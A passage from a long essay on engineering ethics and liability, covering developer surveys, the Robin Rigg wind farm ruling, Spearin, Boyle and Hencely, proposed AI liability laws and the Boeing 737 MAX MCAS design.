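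None of the 19 students who mentioned the Volkswagen scandal would have written the software, compared with 12 of the other 44 who would have. McNamara and colleagues suggest that news stories might influence developers more than codes of ethics do. That may be right, but they did not randomly assign which students knew about Volkswagen, and students who follow such stories may have cared more about ethics to begin with.

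NSPE (2024) reported the main finding in its magazine. The finding also fits a broader review, described by Mittelstadt, that combined earlier studies of codes and professional behavior. The review found that a code's mere existence had no discernible effect on unethical conduct. Codes did have an effect when organizations made them part of their culture and actively enforced them, which ACM and IEEE mostly cannot do. Susan Harrington's older study of information systems workers points to something closer to the compliance view. As McNamara and colleagues summarize it, codes had little effect on whether employees misused computers, while a person's tendency to deny responsibility had a larger effect.

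### What developers with concerns felt able to do

A code of ethics might fail because developers don't notice ethical problems, or because they notice them but can't do much about them. Widder, Zhen and colleagues (2023), in *It's about power*, found many cases of the second. They surveyed 115 software engineers about ethical concerns they had had at work, and interviewed 21 of them. People chose to take part because they had such concerns, so the study cannot show how common the concerns are, but it is more useful for showing what happened after they arose.

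One interviewee had to write a feature that rounded down the GPS coordinates of properties when deciding who could get insurance. He saw that the rounding would wrongly deny some people cover. He had himself lost many of his belongings in a flood. He suggested that the program give a third answer, "maybe", for properties near the boundary so that someone could check them. The client told him she didn't care. His manager reprimanded him for speaking out of turn and threatened to fire him if he didn't do the work, so he quit.

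This engineer had arguably done everything the standard of Case 96-4 required. He explained the problem and recommended a solution, and the client made an informed decision, but this did not help the homeowners.

Another developer had more success when he refused to work on a rushed update to hospital software that he thought would endanger patients. He told his manager to write him up or fire him, and management reconsidered whether it needed the update. Another reported a problem with the safety simulations for construction cranes, and the company investigated at once because there had recently been several well-publicized crane accidents. Developers generally found it easier to get a bug fixed than to challenge the organization's goals. An engineer at a payday lender thought raising his concern would amount to asking the founders to close the company.

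*Ethics in the Software Development Process* (2020) argues roughly that engineers should concentrate on what they can change, and it considers codes of conduct poor guides for software engineers. In its example, a team asked to "find a way to keep birds off some property" can choose among many methods and should weigh their ethical effects. A developer with a tightly written specification has fewer choices, and so fewer ethical questions to answer. This is sensible advice about where to spend effort, but as an account of duty it oddly lets a client shrink the engineer's responsibility by writing more detailed instructions. The insurance client's instructions left no room for a third answer, yet the engineer still seems right to have proposed one.

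Money made a large difference to what people were willing to risk. Interviewees and survey respondents mentioned savings, children, medical conditions and parents who could help with rent. One found it easier to act because he had life insurance money from his father's death. Another said that Indian engineers in the United States on H-1B visas often have to find a new job very quickly or leave the country, so they take whatever is available. An engineer in that position is less free to act otherwise, which is Noorman's third condition for responsibility, so it would be harsh to blame them as much as an engineer with a year's salary in the bank.

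Widder and colleagues also describe an interviewee who used a code in the way Davis hopes. He worried that a job-matching application did not vet employers properly, and he quoted his organization's code of ethics when he asked senior management to invest more or slow down. A director later told him that his career in the aid sector was more or less over.

*A New Digital Divide?* (Miklian and Hoelscher, 2025) reports a later survey of a less self-selected group of developers. In mid-2024, a polling firm questioned 421 developers in Silicon Valley and the wider Bay Area by smartphone. Of these, 81% said their chief executive's or founder's personal beliefs influenced their products a fair amount or a great deal. More than half had regretted the social impact of a project at their current company, according to IT Brew's *What to do when faced with a moral dilemma as a developer* (2026). Yet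 74% said they would implement a feature that restricted "certain human freedoms or liberties", for example by surveilling citizens.

If 74% of developers would build such a feature, Davis's hope that all ten programmers will refuse seems unlikely to be met. Even if the other 26% would all refuse, and each of the ten decided independently, the chance of ten refusals would be 0.26 to the tenth power, or about one in 700,000. The 74% comes from a question about civil liberties, and developers might be much readier to refuse to build an X-ray stand that could crush a patient. They also wouldn't decide independently if they all followed the same code, which is why Davis wants one. But a client needs only one programmer to say yes. One of Widder and colleagues' respondents turned down a contract on ethical grounds, and the company hired someone else. The respondent later thought it would have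 been better to take the job and do it badly.

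## The Robin Rigg wind farm: liable after following a faulty standard

Engineering societies rarely enforce their codes, but courts enforce contracts, and a contract can make a company pay for a failure even if its engineers did nothing wrong. In 2006 the energy company E.ON hired the contractor MT Højgaard to design and install foundations for 60 wind turbines at Robin Rigg, in the Solway Firth between England and Scotland. E.ON required it to follow an international standard, J101, which contained a mistake. A little over a year after MT Højgaard finished the foundations, they began to slip, and the two companies agreed that repairs would cost €26.25 million. In *MT Højgaard A/S v E.ON Climate & Renewables UK Robin Rigg East*, Neuberger (2017) ruled for a unanimous UK Supreme Court, the third court to hear the dispute, that MT Højgaard was liable even though it had worked with due care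 and complied with J101.

### Why the joints slipped

Each turbine at Robin Rigg stands on a monopile, a steel tube just over four meters wide that goes into the seabed. A second steel tube, the transition piece, weighs about 120 tonnes. It fits over the top of the monopile like a sleeve and carries the turbine's tower. Grout fills the 75 mm gap between the tubes. The joint works by friction between the grout and the steel, as Jackson (2015) explained in the Court of Appeal in *MT Højgaard A/S v E.ON Climate and Renewables*.

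J101 included an equation for the strength of this grip. One of its inputs was δ, the height of the tiny bumps on the steel. A note told designers to take δ as 0.00037 times the radius of the pile, but Jackson points out that bumps on steel do not get taller in proportion to the size of the pile. The piles at Robin Rigg were about 4.3 meters wide, with a radius of 2,150 mm, so the note gave:

δ = 0.00037 × 2,150 mm ≈ 0.8 mm

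The right value was about a tenth of that, or 0.08 mm. The note would have given 0.08 mm for a pile about 43 centimeters wide, so it might have worked reasonably well for much narrower piles. That would fit with *Experimental investigation on the development of wear in grouted connections* (Dallyn, El-Hamalawi and colleagues, 2016), which reports that the standards of the time relied on small-scale tests from the oil and gas industry.

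With the wrong value, the joints seemed stronger than they needed to be. Rambøll, the firm that designed them for MT Højgaard, therefore left out shear keys, which are small ridges of weld metal that stop the grout from sliding. Shear keys can concentrate stress and crack the grout, and six of the eight existing offshore wind farms did without them. Researchers at the University of Aalborg had tested joints with and without shear keys and concluded that the keys were unnecessary. But they had tested only how the joints withstood the overturning force of wind and waves, not how much weight the joints could carry, probably because they assumed the weight would not cause a problem.

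Det Norske Veritas (DNV), the Norwegian certification agency that published J101, also evaluated and approved the Robin Rigg design. Because DNV checked the design against its own standard, it was unlikely to find a mistake in the standard. DNV found the error in 2009, after joints began to slip at another wind farm, Egmond aan Zee. It warned MT Højgaard and others that September, seven months too late for Robin Rigg. DNV still issued a certificate for the Robin Rigg project in June 2010, two months after the transition pieces had started to slip.

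PES's *New design practices for offshore wind turbine structures* reports that DNV and its industry partners blamed wear as well as the wrong value of δ, because the grout rubs against the steel as wind and waves bend the structure. Dallyn and colleagues measured this wear in the laboratory and found it was up to 18 times faster in wet joints than in dry ones. They also report that European wind farms had used joints without shear keys on more than 650 monopiles, so MT Højgaard was far from alone in trusting them.

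### Three courts and two reversals

The dispute centred on one paragraph of E.ON's technical requirements, which formed part of the contract. The paragraph required MT Højgaard to design the foundations according to J101, and it also required a design that "shall ensure a lifetime of 20 years". Because of the error in J101, a contractor could follow the standard and still fail to ensure that lifetime.

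The trial judge, Edwards-Stuart, ruled in 2014 that MT Højgaard had not been negligent, because it was reasonable to follow J101 and use its value for δ. But he held the company liable because it had also promised foundations that would last 20 years. It owed both a duty to take care and a duty to achieve a particular result, which he described as "not mutually incompatible" (quoted in Robb, 2016, *Design Liability*).

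The Court of Appeal reversed this in 2015. Jackson concluded that the sentence about 20 years was not a guarantee, although he accepted that it looked like one at first sight. Most of the contract asked for a 20-year "design life", which a structure can have without being certain to last that long. He thought the parties would have put a real guarantee among the contractor's main obligations, and he called this sentence "too slender a thread" to support one. He also asked what MT Højgaard should have done beyond following J101 and E.ON's other requirements. E.ON's barrister answered that it had to "go the extra mile", but Jackson could not see what more that required.

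The Supreme Court reversed the result again because it saw no conflict between the two halves of the paragraph. E.ON had stressed that its requirements were minimums and made the contractor responsible for finding where the design needed something stricter. Neuberger reasoned that MT Højgaard could have used a smaller δ without breaching the contract, so it had to satisfy the more demanding requirement. Shear keys would apparently have prevented the failure too, and the contract let the contractor choose whether to use them. Neuberger rejected the argument about the slender thread because the sentence was clear, even though the contract was long and badly organized.

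The Supreme Court also relied on old cases in which builders had promised the impossible. In one from 1885, Scottish shipbuilders agreed to follow a model the customer had approved and promised that the ship would carry 1,800 tons. They argued that no ship built to that model could carry so much, but they still had to pay damages.

Neuberger leaned towards reading the sentence as MT Højgaard's promise that the design was good enough for 20 years, allowing for the small risk of failure that J101 accepted, rather than a guarantee that every foundation would survive that long. The target in J101 was a risk of between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100,000 per year. At the higher figure, the chance of failure within 20 years is 1 − 0.9999²⁰, or about 0.2%. On this reading, MT Højgaard might not have broken its promise if a freak storm had destroyed one properly designed foundation in its second year. Neuberger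 did not have to settle the point, because the actual foundations did not meet the promise on either reading.

### Three kinds of promise

A contractor can promise to follow a standard, to use reasonable skill and care, or to deliver something that works. The last is a promise of fitness for purpose, and a contractor can break it without being careless. MT Højgaard made all three promises. The courts found that it used reasonable care but did not deliver foundations fit for 20 years.

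MT Højgaard had also followed the standard, except that it had not carried out physical tests of the joints. Jackson found that both E.ON's requirements and J101 called for these tests. But the trial judge had not been persuaded that they would have revealed the problem, so the Court of Appeal awarded E.ON only £10 for the missing tests. The Supreme Court did not discuss them.

This case only slightly weakens the compliance view, because MT Højgaard did not meet the whole specification. It used the specified method but did not deliver the 20-year lifetime that E.ON had also asked for.

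Whether the developer of the hospital's triage model kept its promise depends on which of the three promises it made. If it promised only to run a prescribed test on 1,000 ill patients and reach 95%, it kept its promise. If it promised reasonable care, a court would apply much the same test as for negligence. But if it promised that the model would detect 95% of ill patients wherever a hospital installed it, it broke that promise when the model detected only 91% at the second hospital, even if nobody could have known how the patients there would differ.

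Contractors have good reasons to avoid promising a result. Robb notes that professional indemnity insurance does not usually cover claims based on anything stricter than reasonable skill and care. The contractor's designer will probably have promised only reasonable care too, so the contractor may have to pay its customer without being able to recover the money from the designer. The trade publication SpecFinish asked how contractors are supposed to price the risk of correctly following a design code. They probably can't price it precisely, since nobody knew this code was wrong. But E.ON had not made the mistake either, and DNV was not a party to the case. A contractor can at least charge more for a 20-year promise or decline to make it.

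### Spearin's sewer

American law starts from a rule more favorable to builders. A contractor named Spearin agreed to build a dry dock at the Brooklyn Navy Yard. A brick sewer crossed the site, and the government's plans required him to relocate a section of it. They prescribed the new section's dimensions, materials and location. Spearin followed them exactly, and the government accepted his work.

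About a year later, heavy rain coincided with a high tide, and the sewer burst and flooded the excavation. Investigators found that a dam in a connecting sewer had diverted most of the water into the one Spearin had rebuilt. The dam was not on the plans, and neither side had known about it. Government officials had known that the sewers sometimes overflowed, but had not told Spearin. He refused to continue unless the government took responsibility or made the sewers safe. After 15 months of argument, the government canceled his contract.

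Spearin won $141,180.86, which covered his unpaid costs and $60,000 in lost profit. In *United States v. Spearin* (1918), the US Supreme Court ruled that the government had implicitly warranted that the sewer would be adequate by prescribing it in such detail. The contract required Spearin to examine the site and check the plans, but this did not make him responsible for whether the plans would work. American courts still use the rule. Syfert's *United States v. Spearin*, a page that tracks later citations, includes a 2025 federal appeals court decision.

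The main difference between the two cases is that MT Højgaard promised a result and Spearin did not. Another is that MT Højgaard designed the joints and decided to leave out shear keys, while Spearin had no say in the size or position of the sewer. Jackson quotes a rule from a Canadian case that takes account of both differences. Under it, an owner is generally responsible for defects in its own specification, unless the contractor expressly guaranteed that the work would be fit for a specific purpose or the owner relied on the contractor's skill and judgment.

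Neuberger says British courts generally expect contractors to bear the risk if they promised a result, even when the customer specified the design. British law is also less willing than American law to read a warranty into an owner's plans, so Spearin might well have lost in Britain. In 1876 the House of Lords refused to find such a warranty for a contractor rebuilding Blackfriars Bridge in London, after the iron caissons in the plans turned out to be unsuitable.

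### The company's promise and the engineer's duty

MT Højgaard owed E.ON these duties because it had signed the contract. Henrick Carstens, the Rambøll engineer who designed the joints, was not a party to it. He had not promised E.ON a 20-year lifetime for the foundations, and he almost certainly could not have paid €26.25 million for breaking such a promise.

Neuberger says that MT Højgaard "should have identified" the need for a stricter value of δ. That would be unfair as a criticism of the people who did the work, since the trial judge had found it reasonable to use the value in J101. It makes more sense as a statement about which company bears the risk. Companies can sell promises about things they do not fully control, much as insurers do, and they can owe money when things go wrong without being to blame. But under Noorman's conditions, a person is morally responsible only if they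 could have known that harm might follow, and it is doubtful that Carstens could have.

This is not quite certain, though. Colin Billington, E.ON's expert witness, said that the steel surface Rambøll had calculated was "not credible", and bumps of 0.8 mm do sound large for rolled steel. But the trial judge thought that hindsight had slightly tainted Billington's evidence, and that Billington had wrongly treated δ as a measurement when it was a number chosen to fit test results. An engineer who understood δ as a fitted number would have had less reason to find 0.8 mm suspicious.

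If an engineer at Rambøll had suspected the error in J101 in 2006, he or she should have told someone, even if MT Højgaard had promised only to follow that standard. Under the contract, E.ON could generally claim only for defects that appeared within 24 months of taking over the foundations, but an engineer who discovered the error in the fifth year should still have warned the people running the turbines.

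So an employee can owe less than the company when the company has promised a result that nobody could ensure, or more when the employee knows something that the contract does not require anyone to disclose. The contract protected only E.ON, so a technician hurt by a slipping turbine would have had to sue on other grounds. Contractors can sometimes defend themselves against claims by injured third parties by showing that they followed the customer's specification.

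## A Marine helicopter's escape hatch: when the law lets a specification excuse its builder

On April 27, 1983, a US Marine Corps helicopter crashed into the sea off Virginia Beach during a training exercise. The copilot, David Boyle, survived the impact but could not get out and drowned. His father sued the manufacturer, Sikorsky, a division of United Technologies. Boyle had no contract with Sikorsky, so his father relied on Virginia's tort law, which covers injuries that people cause each other outside any contract. He alleged a design defect, meaning a danger in the intended design. The escape hatch opened outward, and other equipment obstructed its handle.

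An outward-opening hatch is hard to open under water because the water presses on it harder than the air inside does. At a depth of one meter, the difference is about 10,000 newtons per square meter, or 5,000 newtons on a hatch of half a square meter. Until the cabin flooded and the pressure evened out, opening it would be like lifting half a tonne.

The jury awarded Boyle's father $725,000, but an appeals court reversed the verdict. In *Boyle v. United Technologies Corp* (1988), the US Supreme Court held by five votes to four that a military contractor is not liable under state law for a design defect if three conditions are met. The government must have approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment must have conformed to them, and the contractor must have warned the government of any dangers known to the contractor but not to the government.

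### Why the excuse depends on candor

Justice Antonin Scalia, who wrote the majority opinion, started from the government's immunity. Congress lets people sue the United States when its employees are negligent, but not over choices the law leaves to officials' discretion, even if the officials choose badly. Scalia thought selecting a military design was such a choice, because it can mean trading safety against combat effectiveness. If contractors had to pay damages over the design, they would raise their prices, and the government would end up paying for its choice.

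This argument works only if the government made the choice. Scalia gave the example of an order for an air conditioner that specifies the cooling capacity but not the construction. If state law requires a safety feature, the manufacturer can include it and still fulfill the contract, so it has no excuse for leaving it out. Ordering stock helicopters by model number would not count as choosing their outward-opening hatches either.

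The Court required a warning because contractors would otherwise have a reason to hide dangers. A contractor that told the government about a danger might lose the sale, and one that kept quiet would still be immune. Officials would then have to choose without the information they most needed.

Suppose a Sikorsky engineer had tested the hatch in a water tank and found that it would not open. If the Navy did not know this and Sikorsky said nothing, the company would lose its defense. If Sikorsky told the Navy, and the Navy kept the hatch anyway, the company would keep its defense. This rule is close to what NSPE's ethics board asked of Engineer A, who had to report his doubts about the software and let his employer decide. The rule also makes the company's immunity depend on its engineers, since managers can pass on only what somebody tells them.

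But the contractor has to disclose only what it actually knows. If nobody at Sikorsky had thought about how the crew would get out underwater, the company would have had nothing to disclose and could have kept its protection. The programmer of the X-ray stand, who never thought about the patient, would have met this condition too. So a contractor, like Engineer A's company, has a reason not to run tests.

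The justices could have adopted a stricter rule from another appeals court, which protected contractors that had played at most a minimal part in the design. Any other contractor had to warn the government of the risks, tell it about safer designs it reasonably knew of, and get clear permission to go ahead. Scalia said this might be "a perfectly reasonable tort rule", but he thought it would discourage contractors from helping with designs. He also thought officials could make a real policy decision about a design somebody else had drawn up.

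The Supreme Court left open whether Sikorsky was immune. It sent the case back because it could not tell whether the appeals court had weighed the evidence itself, which was the jury's job.

### Brennan's dissent

Justice William Brennan objected that the new defense could protect a contractor whose mistake any competent engineer would have caught. The government's approval might be "no more than a rubber stamp" from an official who had not noticed the defect or lacked the expertise to find it. He also thought the rule would reach beyond the military, to mail trucks and the elevators in government buildings. Congress had considered several bills to protect contractors and passed none, and Brennan did not think five judges should create that protection instead.

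Brennan pointed out that if the helicopter had crashed three miles further out, a federal law on deaths at sea would have let the family sue. Scalia replied that this was not necessarily so. Brennan also doubted that immunity would save the government money, because contractors who have to pay for deaths have a reason to prevent them, and the government then loses fewer pilots.

His best point is probably that Sikorsky helped design the helicopter, whereas the contractor the Court protected in 1940 had built dikes on the Missouri River under the direction of government engineers. When a builder drafts a specification and a busy official signs it, the builder's conformity to it is weak evidence that anyone weighed the danger. Scalia answered that the first two conditions ensure that an official considered the feature in question. Whether they do depends on how much scrutiny courts require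 before they call a design "approved".

### A narrower excuse since April 2026

In 2016 Ahmad Nayeb, a Taliban operative, carried out a suicide bombing at Bagram Airfield in Afghanistan, where he worked for a subcontractor of Fluor Corporation. Winston Hencely, a 20-year-old soldier, confronted him before he could reach a larger crowd. The explosion killed five people and wounded 17, and it left Hencely permanently disabled.

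The Army had approved Nayeb for the job even though it knew of his past involvement with the Taliban. But it required Fluor to escort him, and keep him in constant view, whenever he was away from his work site. Army investigators found Fluor primarily responsible for the attack. Fluor had let Nayeb borrow tools that he did not need for his work, and he used them to make the bomb. On the day of the attack, he went undetected for nearly an hour.

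Lower courts dismissed Hencely's lawsuit, partly by extending *Boyle* to combat zones. On April 22, 2026, the Supreme Court revived it by six votes to three in *Hencely v. Fluor Corp*. Justice Clarence Thomas wrote that *Boyle* protects a contractor only when the government directed it to do the very thing the lawsuit is about. The Army had required Fluor to hire Afghans, but not to leave Nayeb unsupervised. Justice Samuel Alito dissented, arguing that the military had weighed the risks of hiring Afghans against its long-term goals, and that state courts should not judge security arrangements in a war zone.

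*Boyle* is still good law. Thomas described the contract in that case as requiring an outward-opening hatch, so the same facts would probably produce the same result today. But he stressed that a contractor generally has no protection when the specifications do not mention the feature that hurt someone. Bloomberg Law's *Battlefield Contractors Confront Risks After High Court Ruling* reports that people can now pursue their lawsuits by showing that what the contractor did differed from what the government wanted.

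The hospital's triage requirement is like the order for the air conditioner. It sets a result, 95%, and lets the developer decide how to achieve it. The developer could have met that target and also checked how the model handled patients with unusual symptoms. So even if a military hospital had bought the model, *Boyle* would probably not excuse the developer.

### Relying on a private customer's plans

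Private contractors have an older excuse, which American lawyers call the contract-specification defense. In January 1919 a construction firm finished a government depot in South Schenectady, New York. That March, a canopy there collapsed under snowdrifts up to three feet deep and killed Edward Ryan, a government employee. The government's plans had set the angle of the supporting rods too low, and the builder had followed them.

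In *Ryan v. Feeney & Sheehan Building Co* (1924), New York's highest court held that the firm was a builder, not an architect, and could rely on the plans unless they were so clearly defective that an ordinary, prudent builder would have noticed the danger. An expert testified that the mistake was obvious to him from the plan, but this rule can excuse a builder for carrying out a mistake that would be obvious to an engineer.

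A more recent case shows that the defense can defeat even a severely injured person's claim against the builder. Dean Hatch drove a trailer for a pipe manufacturer, ADS. ADS had designed the trailer's hydraulic side gates and hired a company called Trail King to build them. In 2007, after air got into the hydraulics, a gate fell on Hatch and paralyzed him from the chest down. He argued that an inexpensive safety chain would have prevented the accident. A jury found for Trail King, and a federal appeals court upheld the verdict in *Hatch v. Trail King Industries, Inc.* (2011). The court followed the Restatement (Second) of Torts, an influential summary of American law, which says that a contractor need not "sit in judgment on the plans" unless they are obviously and gravely dangerous.

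Two years before the accident, Trail King had told ADS about a new valve kit designed to stop a gate from crashing down if the hydraulics failed. ADS declined to buy it. The court mentioned this only in a footnote, and Trail King's defense did not depend on it. Morally, though, the offer seems to excuse Trail King better than its compliance with the plans does, because the offer gave ADS, which controlled the design, a chance to make the trailers safer.

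The usual argument for the defense is that it would be unfair to blame a company for a design it did not make. The First Circuit cites an earlier decision that a manufacturer working from a customer's plans should have to test only whether the product matches them. That comes close to writing the compliance view into law, because it leaves the builder to verify the product and the customer to validate it. Ohio's supreme court added that a company making a product for a single buyer cannot spread the cost of accidents over many customers.

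Ausness's *Danger Is My Business*, however, says that protecting manufacturers in all but the worst cases arguably weakens their incentive to make safe products. Courts have not always enforced the exception for obvious dangers. Kentucky's supreme court protected a manufacturer after a worker fell from the open side of a raised bucket, even though the danger was "open and obvious". Injured workers may also be unable to sue the employer that designed the product, because workers' compensation often replaces such lawsuits. According to the law firm MGC's *It's All in the Details*, courts in New Jersey, Kansas, Texas and Wisconsin are among those following a minority rule that protects manufacturers less.

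Most AI developers would find the defense hard to use because they make most of the design decisions themselves, such as choosing the data and training method. The defense would better suit a subcontractor that labels medical images exactly as the developer instructs.

### When everyone else does the same

The triage engineers might instead argue that nobody in their field checks results for separate groups of patients. In March 1928, two tugs were towing coal barges from Norfolk to New York when a gale came up, and two of the barges sank off New Jersey. Four other tows had taken shelter, partly because of a radio weather forecast. The owner of the two tugs had not supplied them with radios, and the masters' own radios were not working. Only one towing line equipped its tugs with receivers.

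In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), Judge Learned Hand held the tugs liable for half the damages for the lost barges, which were themselves in poor condition. An adequate radio was cheap and reasonably reliable, and could warn a crew of storms it had no other way to foresee. Hand accepted that common practice is usually reasonable, but wrote that "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting a new device, so courts ultimately decide what care requires. He did not strictly need to go that far, because he also found that tug owners had no settled custom about radios.

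Courts usually, but not always, defer more to custom when they judge professionals, as the California court did in 1953. In 1974 Washington's supreme court found ophthalmologists negligent for not giving a patient under 40 a simple pressure test for glaucoma, although standard practice did not call for one. Someone suing the triage engineers could make a similar argument. If the engineers already had a record of symptoms, breaking down the results would have taken perhaps an hour, so they might be liable even though other developers skipped the check.

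Safety regulations work in much the same way. Under the *Restatement (Third) of Torts* (2010), breaking a safety law is generally negligence in itself if the law was meant to prevent that type of accident and protect that type of victim. But under Section 4 of a companion volume, the *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability* (1998), a court can consider a product's compliance with safety regulations as evidence and still find the product defective. This makes sense if regulators usually set minimums and leave companies to do more where necessary.

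Sometimes, though, regulators have deliberately decided that companies need not do more. Geistfeld (2023) argues that courts defer to a regulation when it rests on a policy decision relevant to the lawsuit. Ausness discusses a driver who hit a tree in a 1987 Honda and sued because it had no driver's airbag. Federal regulators had chosen to phase in airbags and other passive restraints gradually, partly to give manufacturers time to improve them. The Supreme Court ruled in 2000 that the lawsuit would interfere with that decision. As in *Boyle*, the law excuses the manufacturer because someone with authority had considered the question.

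A stronger defense for companies that follow regulations would make their liability more predictable. It would also let specialists weigh the risks and costs for everyone, whereas a jury sees only the one injured person before it. But regulators can be slow, and they may have goals other than safety. When Congress wrote the warnings for cigarette packets, it also wanted to protect the economy from differing state rules. The Supreme Court later held that smokers could not sue over the lack of stronger warnings after 1969, even though the official ones were plainly inadequate.

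### Immunity for developers who publish

Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced the Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise (RISE) Act on June 12, 2025. It would give AI developers a safe harbor, protecting those who meet certain conditions from liability when licensed professionals, such as doctors or lawyers, use their systems at work and the systems make errors.

According to VentureBeat's *Senator's RISE Act would require AI developers to list training data*, the developer would have to publish a model card and a model specification. The model card describes the training data, evaluation methods and results, intended uses and limitations. The specification contains the system prompt and other instructions that shape the model's behavior. LegisTrack's *RISE Act of 2025* adds that the developer could redact only trade secrets unrelated to safety and would have to justify each redaction in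 writing. The developer would also have to give professionals clear documentation of how the system can fail.

The bill has made no visible progress. FYI's *Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise (RISE) Act of 2025* lists no cosponsors, and PolicySoup's *S. 2081 (119th) Bill Overview* shows it still in the Senate Commerce Committee a year after its introduction. The bill will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the current session ends in early January 2027.

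The Office of Senator Cynthia Lummis argues that the bill does not grant blanket immunity, because developers would have to disclose how their models work and professionals would remain responsible for their own advice. The argument has some force. A doctor who knows a triage model misses certain symptoms can watch for them, but a developer who fears lawsuits may be reluctant to publish such weaknesses. Immunity in exchange for disclosure could remove that fear, much as the warning condition in *Boyle* was meant to keep contractors from hiding what they knew.

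But in *Boyle* an official had to approve the design. Under the RISE Act, the developer writes the specification, and nobody has to approve it. The developers who found the 20% detection rate would have to disclose it, but if they had never looked, they would have no such failure to report. A careful hospital might be able to tell from the evaluation methods in the model card that nobody had checked. A busy doctor probably wouldn't notice, and the patient is unlikely to read the card.

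The security expert Schneier (2026) argues in *AI and Liability* that companies should be responsible for their AI systems' errors. If a company is liable for its human employees' mistakes but not for its AI's, he writes, it has a strong reason to replace the humans. He cites a German court that held Google liable for its AI search summaries and rejected the defense that users can check the answers themselves. His argument about incentives applies less to the RISE Act, which would leave the doctor liable. But the doctor may have no practical way to check a model's answer, and only the developer can retrain the model.

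Texas has a much narrower safe harbor. The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, in force since January 1, 2026, bans certain intentional abuses, such as building AI to encourage people to harm themselves. A company has a defense if it discovers a violation through internal review and substantially complies with a recognized risk framework, such as the one from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. The defense rewards companies for looking for problems, which the RISE Act barely does. But only the state's attorney general can enforce the act, so the defense does not protect a company from an injured person's lawsuit.

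A bill proposed in Illinois in 2026, SB 3444, would offer far more protection. It would shield developers of the most advanced models from liability for very large harms if they had published safety and transparency reports and had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. Supporters can say this gives developers clear rules for a risk that no insurer could easily price. But a developer that was merely careless would keep its immunity, even though ordinary negligence law exists largely to deal with carelessness.

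### Liability without negligence in Europe

The European Union has taken nearly the opposite approach. Its new Product Liability Directive applies to products that companies put on the market from December 9, 2026, and it counts software, including AI systems, as a product. An injured person has to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the harm, but doesn't have to prove negligence. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires.

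A manufacturer has a defense if the law itself required the feature that made the product defective, but following a specification or meeting the regulatory minimum is not enough on its own. A company that makes only a component has a defense more like Trail King's, if the defect came from the design of the larger product or from instructions given by that product's manufacturer. Manufacturers can also argue that no one could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, though EU countries can restrict this defense. If a company fails to disclose relevant evidence when a court orders it to, the court must presume the product was defective.

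If the triage model misses a patient with unusual symptoms at the second hospital, she would have to show in a negligence case that competent engineers would have checked for patients like her. Under the directive, she would instead have to show that people are entitled to expect better than a 20% detection rate for such patients. The developer could reply that no triage system detects everyone, and that nurses miss some of these patients too.

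This makes it easier for patients to recover their losses, since they can rarely find out what happened inside a software company. The developer can also spread the cost over all its customers by raising its prices slightly. But a developer that took every reasonable precaution may have to pay as much as one that took none, so some developers may keep useful medical software out of Europe. The directive makes companies liable rather than their employees.

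## The Boeing 737 MAX and the problem of many hands

Under rules like Europe's, a company can owe damages even if nobody finds out which of its engineers was at fault. Two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX show how hard it can be to find out. On October 29, 2018, Lion Air flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea 13 minutes after leaving Jakarta. On March 10, 2019, Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed six minutes after leaving Addis Ababa. Together the crashes killed 346 people. Each time, a faulty sensor led flight-control software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) to push the nose down repeatedly. MCAS did not use machine learning, but many teams worked on it, as with most AI systems, and several people at Boeing had noticed parts of the danger years earlier.

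*The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, is the fullest account of who knew what. It is harsh on Boeing, but it quotes the company's internal emails at length and includes some of Boeing's replies.

### How MCAS worked, and how it grew

In 2011 Airbus was offering a more fuel-efficient rival. Boeing thought it had no time to design a new airplane, so it decided to put larger engines on its existing 737. The 737 sits close to the ground, so Boeing had to mount the engines further forward and higher up. This changed how the airplane behaved at a high angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. If that angle gets too large, the wing loses lift and the airplane stalls. When the MAX's nose was already high, engine thrust tended to push it higher. In one steep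 test turn, pilots also felt the control column slacken, although the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) requires a smooth transition. Boeing considered adding small metal vanes to the wings, but they did not solve the problem, so it turned to software.

MCAS lowered the nose by tilting the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail. It acted only when the pilots were flying by hand, the flaps were up and the angle of attack seemed too high. Pilots could interrupt it with switches on the control wheel. But if the sensor still showed a high angle, MCAS tilted the stabilizer again five seconds later, according to the US National Transportation Safety Board's recommendations in *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019).

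In the original design, MCAS worked only at higher speeds and could tilt the stabilizer by at most 0.6 degrees. Then test pilots found that the MAX handled badly near a stall at lower speeds too. In March 2016 Boeing extended MCAS to those speeds and let it tilt the stabilizer by up to 2.5 degrees, about four times as far.

Every MAX has two angle-of-attack sensors, but MCAS used only one on each flight. The sensors stick out near the nose, where birds and airport equipment sometimes hit them. CNN found at least 216 reports since 2004 of such sensors failing or needing repair, replacement or adjustment. An earlier MCAS that Boeing built for an Air Force tanker used at least two sensors, acted only once per activation and let pilots override it by pulling back on the stick. When the FAA (2021) reviewed the MAX for its return to service, the first safety issues it listed were MCAS's use of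 a single sensor and its repeated commands.

On the Lion Air flight, the left sensor read about 20 degrees higher than the right one, and MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times. It had done much the same to another crew in the same airplane the day before. A third pilot in the cockpit told that crew to cut the power to the stabilizer motor, and they landed safely. Their captain reported several warnings to the mechanics but did not mention the motor, so the next crew did not know what had saved the airplane.

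### The four-second assumption

Boeing rated a mistaken activation of MCAS in normal flight as a "major" hazard, which is less serious than "hazardous" or "catastrophic". The rating determined how much protection the design needed. AirInsight quotes the Indonesian investigators' finding that a major hazard did not require Boeing to analyze the failure more rigorously. If Boeing had rated it catastrophic, relying on a single sensor would have been very hard to defend, since under FAA guidance no single failed part should cause a catastrophe.

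The rating depended on Boeing's assumption that pilots would recognize a runaway stabilizer, an emergency they already knew, and respond within about four seconds. Boeing made similar assumptions for all its airplanes, in line with FAA guidance. But an international panel that reviewed the certification found no studies to support the guidance on pilots' reaction times.

Boeing tested its assumption about how pilots would respond by moving the stabilizer in a simulator as MCAS would. In both crashes, a faulty sensor also made the control column shake and set off warnings about airspeed and altitude. The NTSB found that Boeing had not simulated these alerts. The airline pilots therefore had to deal with several problems at once and work out which mattered most, while the test pilots had only one. Neither the two crews who crashed nor the crew who landed safely responded as Boeing had assumed.

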